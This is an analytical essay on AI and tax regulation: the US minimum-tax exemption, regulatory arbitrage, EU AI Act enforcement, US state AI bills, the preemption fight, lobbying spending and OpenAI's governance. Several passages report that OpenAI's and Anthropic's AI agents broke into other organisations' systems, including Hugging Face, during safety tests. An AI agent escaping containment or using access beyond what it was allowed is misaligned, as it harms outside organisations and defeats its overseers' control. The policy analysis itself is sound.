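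British tax officials estimate that the exemption will reduce the country's revenue from the minimum tax by about £600 million a year (about 27 per cent), to £1.6 billion, according to Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption*. American businesses are still fighting what remains of the tax. In September 2026 Belgium's Constitutional Court let an American business group continue a case against the Belgian version, because it may still affect American companies' subsidiaries there, as Pinner (2026) reports in *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*.

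The companies got most of what they wanted, but it is unclear how much of this they caused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the exemption as a matter of American sovereignty, and an administration with that view might have demanded it without any lobbying.

The same kind of pressure can support a limit. In June 2022 Hungary vetoed the EU law that would introduce the minimum tax, and three weeks later the Biden administration gave notice that it was ending a tax treaty with Hungary. Hungary dropped its veto that December. Világgazdaság's *Félpénz jött be az adóból* (2026) reports that some people thought the tax dispute was only a pretext, and that the Democratic administration was acting out of dislike for Hungary's conservative government. American officials had also criticised the treaty since at least 2010.

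American pressure has changed rules on technology companies too. Canada planned a tax on the revenue of large digital firms, most of them American. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

The European Union has resisted American pressure for longer. Trump has repeatedly accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms, and his administration has threatened tariffs and other trade measures. Even so, in July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Google a total of €890 million under a law on the market power of large platforms. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that Google changed how it displays search results that September. Part of the difference is probably that Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, while the EU has a much larger economy.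 But American pressure may still have had an effect on the EU, since outsiders cannot see which cases the Commission decided not to open.

### Rules that follow the customer

A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in a territory, wherever the firm is based. A company that moves abroad still has to obey it or give up those customers. If moving no longer offers an escape, the lax country in the game gains much less when the other one regulates:

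| | B regulates | B stays lax |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| A stays lax | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B regulates, A gets 3 by regulating and 2 by staying lax. If B stays lax, A gets 2 by regulating and 1 by staying lax. Regulating is now better for A whatever B does.

This assumes that each country has a market companies would not want to lose. A smaller country might only partly prevent companies from escaping its rules, so that it gets 0.5 by regulating alone while its lax neighbour gets 2.5. Each country would then regulate if the other did, because it would get 3 instead of 2.5, but neither would want to go first, because it would get 0.5 instead of 1. An agreement to regulate between two such countries would last, because neither would gain by leaving it.

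Strict rules can also spread without an agreement. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States, and carmakers needed its drivers as customers. Congress later let other states adopt California's standards, and in 1990 it brought the national limits closer to them.

The effect requires a large, rich market with strict rules. It also works better for rules about a product than for rules about how a factory makes it, since a country can inspect an imported car more easily than a foreign factory. Companies that already meet the strict rules may support extending them to their competitors.

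The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in an article in 2012 and a book in 2020. She argues that the EU can set standards for the world when five conditions hold:

- the market is large enough that companies will not abandon it;
- its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules;
- its politicians want strict rules;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers;
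- companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

Companies' responses to the EU's 2018 data protection law show why the last condition matters. Microsoft offered the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook also kept selling in Europe, but it changed the terms for about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, who had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so that the law would not cover them.

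### Which parts of AI can move

Customers are the least mobile part of the AI business. A developer that wants to sell to German hospitals has to sell in Germany, wherever it trained the model.

A data centre is hard to move once it is built. Abiri cites an OpenAI analysis that put the cost of a very large, five-gigawatt data centre at up to $100 billion. However, a developer can build its next one in another country, so threats to move are mostly about future investment.

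Chips are easy to ship, but governments can restrict their sale. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it allows some under licence. Chinese companies have responded by stockpiling chips and renting computing power through the cloud. Renting lets a developer train a model on chips in another country without importing them.

Many AI researchers have already moved between countries. In 2022, 47 per cent of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China, according to figures Abiri cites, and many of them worked elsewhere. But moving requires visas and is harder for people with families, so a company that relocated its laboratory would probably lose some of its researchers.

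A trained model is a computer file, so it is the easiest part of an AI business to move. If a developer publishes the file, people anywhere can copy and run it, and a government cannot recall those copies by fining the developer. The company can also move its legal residence and its rights to the model abroad, which makes AI profits as easy to shift as profits from patents.

A tax on AI profits is therefore the most exposed to arbitrage, followed by a rule that depends on where developers train their models, and then a rule on sales.

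Bradford's last condition holds for some AI rules and not for others. Training a model is expensive, so a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If European law requires the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, people elsewhere benefit too. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung (2022) judged it likely that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread this way. But developers can easily vary features and release dates by region. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a coming model from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment.

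### Europe's first use of its powers over AI developers

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for access to the EU market. Since August 2025, it has placed duties on companies, including foreign ones, that offer general-purpose models there. The makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Companies have longer to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

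The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it is building secure facilities to do so. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

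The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

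In a harder case, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed during the summer that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems during safety tests. The Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and whether any had affected European firms. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and had not yet penalised either company.

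The case may test how far a market-access rule can reach. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the European market. The official cited the break-in at the software platform Hugging Face. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to deal with risks that arise during development, which may help the Commission.

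If the lawyers are right, a rule that applies at the point of sale would not cover accidents that happen before a sale. The developer's home government could regulate testing directly, but it is the government most likely to worry about losing the developer.

The EU has shown that it can make American developers answer questions about what happened inside their laboratories, but not yet that it can make them change anything. A formal investigation could provoke the American government further.

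### The argument about China

In the United States, opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would hand the lead to China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the government that year of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and both OpenAI and Google cited national security in arguing against a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

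The argument is persuasive because, in the two-country game, America gets 0 and China gets 4 if America regulates alone. A market-access rule can do little to change this, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Chinese developers have users in the United States, but many of these developers publish their models for anyone to download.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that these payoffs are wrong. He argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, regulation slows developers down enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hurried development takes away.

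His best evidence is that leads in AI don't last long. On a popular website where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Rivals can catch up because developers publish much of their research, staff change employers, and later companies can reach the same results more cheaply.

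These figures are nearly two years old and may exaggerate how fast China caught up. On a widely used test of general knowledge, for example, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were close to the highest realistic score. Near that limit, the gap has to shrink even if one model is still much better at harder work.

A short lead also does not settle the argument in Abiri's favour, because the outcome depends on how much delay a particular rule causes. If America is six months ahead, it would keep its lead after a two-month delay but lose it after an eight-month one. Reporting accidents or protecting whistleblowers should barely delay a developer, whereas waiting for a licence could take a long time. Abiri's evidence that regulation causes little delay comes largely from environmental rules, and it may not apply to AI, which develops much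 faster than car manufacturing.

China also regulates its developers. Its July 2023 rules on AI services offered to the public require security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values". The government dropped a stricter licensing requirement from the draft, apparently because it wanted the industry to grow. Chinese leaders, much like American ones, describe AI as a contest between great powers, so each government can cite the other to justify keeping its own rules light.

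An agreement between the United States and China could in principle remove that reason. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China calls the "AI" dialogue; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

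Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but neither has promised to limit its developers if the other does the same.

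## Which AI laws have companies fought, and which have they supported?

Frontier developers have mostly opposed bills that would let a government punish them before an accident or stop them from releasing a model. They have been more willing to support bills that make them publish safety plans and report incidents. But the companies differ a good deal, and some have changed position. Letters, official comments and lobbying filings document what they asked for, but their motives are much harder to establish, as is whether a request caused a bill to change.

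### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI mainly by use. It put strict duties on systems used for high-risk purposes such as hiring or policing, and contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. In 2022 EU governments began discussing whether to treat those models as high-risk too. That September OpenAI argued in a paper sent to the Commission that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Billy Perrigo of *TIME* published the paper in June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation.

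OpenAI asked that the AI Act not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing. The European Parliament's version did not treat the models that way, but it gave their developers separate duties. OpenAI's request is documented, but its effect on the text can only be inferred.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on developers with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France was home to the developer Mistral, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of technology companies, had lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up his case independently. Another described attempts to widen the Act's exemption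 for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and to raise the computation threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

The agreement of December 2023 kept the binding duties that companies had opposed, but gave them part of what they wanted on exemptions. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally face heavier duties on serious risks. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model is in the riskiest group.

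Companies had more success in delaying the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the rules on high-risk uses. The final version came into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It moves most of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028.

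The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, which was the Commission's official reason for the delay. Its leaders also wanted lighter rules by then. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. Either reason could have led to a delay without the companies' letter. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

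### California's two attempts

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone had been harmed.

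Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to rely on liability after a catastrophe instead of enforcement beforehand, and it objected to a proposed new state agency for frontier models. In August legislators dropped the agency, restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm, and softened the standard of care. Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's amendments, but not all. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

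OpenAI wrote to Wiener that August to oppose the bill, arguing that Congress should deal with such risks. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, while Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. Many AI researchers also supported it, although others argued that it would damage open-source development. Several of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, called for its defeat.

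California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, which might give the public a false sense of security. Companies had made the same argument, as had academics with no stake in the outcome. Companies publicly opposed the bill, but nobody outside the governor's office can say how much their opposition influenced his decision.

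Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. All developers it covers must report serious incidents to the state and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a company with annual sales of $10 billion takes in every hour. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

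Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI wrote to the governor in August without endorsing the bill. It suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade associations representing large technology companies opposed the bill. Legislators removed audits from the bill, which suited much of the industry, but this does not show who persuaded them to do so.

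### New York and other states

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that huge fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power.

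Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the ban on release. But developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law, which takes effect in January 2027. Their support for the amended version is weak evidence that they would have accepted the original.

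The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. In May 2026, CCIA asked the governor of Connecticut to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Colorado has retreated from a law it passed in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's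 legislators had been arguing over the original law's cost since it passed.

In Utah the documented opposition came from the federal government. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Republican Doug Fiefia's transparency bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Some companies probably welcomed the White House's opposition, but the letter is not evidence that any of them asked for it. Despite defying the White House, Fiefia won a June primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast.

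State legislators have kept proposing AI rules, such as Illinois's SB 315. Two California bills from 2025, which carried over into 2026, would change who checks the developers. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. Even a company that disliked inspection might accept it in return for that protection. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct.

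### The fight over preemption

A national law could override, or preempt, all these state laws. The technology industry and its allies in Washington have sought such a law since early 2025, but Congress has not passed one.

Some of the companies' requests are public because the Trump administration invited comments on its AI strategy in February 2025. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* (Dinesh) compares the comments of seven large companies with the administration's AI Action Plan, published five months later. Amazon and Google asked the federal government to preempt what they described as a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership" between developers and the federal government, together with preemption of state rules on frontier model security, and cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had already vetoed it. The plan proposed withholding some federal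 funding from states with burdensome AI rules.

Dinesh argues that such similarities cannot be coincidence, because agencies must consider the comments they receive. But that legal duty applies to binding regulations, and the plan was a policy document from an administration that already disliked regulation. More specific matches are better evidence of influence. For example, Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan said the government would explore one. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all asked for looser controls on exports of chips or models, and the plan called for stricter enforcement instead.

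In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against this moratorium in the *New York Times*, which put Anthropic at odds with most of the industry. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors also objected, as did children's online safety groups. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

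The administration then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as void where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC says that neither the president nor the commission can override state law without a statute.

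In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill in Congress that offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for overriding state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Then 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court.

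Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have overridden state duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and it left states free to protect children and to regulate businesses that use AI. In November the Democrats won control of both chambers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version, which would let states require more than the federal law but not less. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

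A federal floor, which leaves states free to set stricter rules, gives companies much less than they asked for. If the federal law required a report within 15 days and New York required one within 72 hours, a developer would still have to meet New York's deadline. Keith reported that Matt Schruers of CCIA said on 1 December that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach and that preemption was not an objective in itself. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied in effect that Congress could provide such an approach by matching the strongest state protections.

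CCIA also argues that preemption would save the federal government money, about $600 billion by 2035 according to its chief economist. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Companies must also report their own lobbying costs every quarter. The newest filings cover July to September 2026.

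| Federal lobbying in 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the other two come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying that quarter, slightly more than Anthropic.

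Together, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported $5.79 million for those three months. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts their total at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. POGO may have counted reports that the filings quoted by Infobae leave out. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those would make the companies hard to compare, but would not explain why two totals for the same companies differ.

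Meta's lead in lobbying spending is also smaller than it looks when only AI is considered. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, but Meta also lobbies on social media, privacy and competition. Dinesh counted the bills each company lobbied on in 2024 and how many had titles that mentioned AI or a related term. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied only on AI bills, compared with 11 of 43 bills for Meta and 7 of 108 for Amazon. Bill titles are a crude test, since a bill on electricity supply can matter a great deal to an AI company.

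Large companies have far more lobbyists in Washington than smaller ones. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 federal lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them.

Spending totals do not show which side a company took. Anthropic has supported several of the laws above and now outspends OpenAI, which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, overlooked when he told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that filings list the subjects lobbyists discussed, but not the positions they took or whether they succeeded. Anthropic's latest filing lists AI provisions in a children's safety bill, controls on chip exports, and a proposal to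 make data centre companies cover electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI's lists safety oversight, cybersecurity tests, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could help developers warn one another about dangers, but it could also help them coordinate in ways that competition law exists to prevent.

### Attempts to measure influence

Researchers have tried to find out how companies exert influence across many AI rules at once. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, among them a congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts most often named these channels of influence:

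| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by steering them towards rules for particular uses of AI and away from rules for the models themselves. They can also set it through good practice. When Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, it gave legislators a template, and an expert worried that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later required large developers to publish similar policies.

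The Senate's early hearings gave companies a chance to do this. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, with testimony from 21 people, and found that the overwhelming majority of participants came from the technology industry.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American policy, although many worried about how much influence they had. The experts gave that judgement almost three years ago, before SB 1047, the moratorium and the super PACs, and before any government was enforcing rules for general-purpose models. The interview counts also measure which tactics informed people noticed, and those may differ from the tactics that work. Only four experts called donations important in early 2024, and more would surely do so now.

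Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and looked for them in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common patterns were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and breaches or contentious interpretations of copyright, privacy, competition and labour law.

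The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it can't show how common or effective they are. Journalists write about conflict more than routine cooperation, and the researchers chose events at which companies had strong reasons to lobby. A chief executive's claim to a reporter that a rule would slow innovation counts as an instance, whether or not it is true and whether or not any official believes it. Most of the 249 instances are therefore better described as attempts at influence than as capture. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers acknowledges that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

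Tran and colleagues studied public comments on AI rules, a source that does not depend on which stories journalists choose to cover. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to the groups that represent them.

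About half of the businesses' comments cited their own research at least once, which was not reliably different from other groups. But 64 per cent of businesses' citations of their own research were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a lead for further work because it rests on only 117 citations by businesses. They also suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy may be a way to delay regulation, given how little evidence the companies supply. Their data cannot show this because the data exclude private meetings.

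### Why companies ask for rules

Some companies have asked for AI regulation since before any existed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. There are four common explanations for such requests: the company is worried about its technology, wants legal certainty, hopes to burden its rivals, or wants a weak national law to replace strict state ones. A company can have all four motives, but they lead it to want different laws.

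The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about companies' motives for supporting regulation. One thought some companies really considered public safety a priority. Another suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

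Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium is the best evidence of sincere concern. The moratorium would have freed Anthropic from state AI laws, so a company that wanted only lighter or simpler rules should have supported it. Its position also hurt the company politically. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

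The rest of Anthropic's record is less clear. It endorsed SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did, and asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, which would have required more. Anthropic might reply that premature enforcement would have locked in bad safety tests, and someone who cares about safety could reasonably think so. But a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit researchers and sell to careful businesses, so it gains something from supporting regulation even if its concern about safety is sincere.

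A desire for legal certainty explains OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom quite well, since a developer that could satisfy California by following the EU's code would have one set of procedures instead of two. But it cannot explain why a company would prefer a weak national rule to a strict one. If one state gave developers 15 days to report an incident and another gave them 72 hours, a national deadline of either 72 hours or 30 days would create a single standard. A company that wanted only certainty would accept either deadline.

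Critics have long said that safety arguments serve incumbents. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Altman's licensing proposal could have protected incumbents. Supporters of regulation usually reply that most later proposals exempt small developers. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that worries about barriers to entry make little sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

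Exemptions protect start-ups, but not the smallest companies that the law covers. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 2 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, and 0.02 per cent from one that earns $50 billion. Rules can also hurt large rivals that do business differently. Meta let anyone download its models, so it had more reason than OpenAI to fear liability for what strangers did with them. Raising rivals' costs may therefore be a motive in some cases, but it explains little of how companies have responded to AI laws. OpenAI, which led the market, opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company that wanted licensing to keep competitors out would have kept asking for it.

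The aim of replacing state laws fits OpenAI's record better. In March 2025 it asked for a voluntary federal arrangement that would override state rules. On 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, it called for mandatory national regulation. Between those dates, California and New York had passed laws, the Senate had rejected the moratorium, and most voters had come to favour regulation. OpenAI could no longer expect to avoid rules, so a national law it had helped write may have looked like the best available outcome.

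Sincere concern could also explain the change. In July OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and an accident like that can change people's minds about whether voluntary measures are enough. The break-in also made strict legislation more likely, so the timing of OpenAI's announcement doesn't show what its motive was.

Trahan's new bill would help show whether a developer wants national rules because AI is dangerous or mainly to get rid of state laws. The bill sets a federal floor, meaning states can demand more than it requires. A developer concerned about the danger has little reason to object if New York or California does so. One that mainly wants to get rid of the state laws would likely support the federal duties but lobby against the floor. What a company tells congressional staff about the floor will be better evidence of its motives than a public call for regulation.

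## Can AI companies limit themselves?

A developer that thinks its technology is dangerous can restrict itself before a law requires it. It may want to reassure customers and future employees, or persuade legislators that they need not act. Its leaders may also distrust their own future judgement and want to make it hard to cut corners when a rival is about to overtake them. Anthropic also wants rivals to copy its practices, which it calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

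Keeping a promise to limit itself can be expensive for an AI company. Suppose a developer promises to stop training if its next model looks dangerous, and breaking that promise would cost it $2 billion in lost business and goodwill. If its rivals also stop, pausing costs $1 billion, so it keeps the promise. If they continue, pausing costs $5 billion, so it loses less by breaking the promise. A $4 billion fine from an authority the developer does not control would raise the cost of breaking the promise to $6 billion, so it would pause whatever its rivals did. But the fine would have no effect if the developer could rewrite the promise first.

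An AI company is most likely to keep a promise to limit itself if someone outside the company can enforce the promise, breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it, and the company cannot change it alone.

### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and left the non-profit's board in control. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Sam Altman had helped design this arrangement.

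On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held valuable equity in the company, according to TIME, and the dismissal threatened its valuation of more than $80 billion. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

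OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone keep working for the company or investing in it. The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce a safety limit, because the directors never said that they acted because of a dangerous model, and they explained little to the staff. Directors with public evidence of a danger might have kept more support.

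In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose, and the non-profit would have given up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and their assets. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge. In October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on conditions.

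The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

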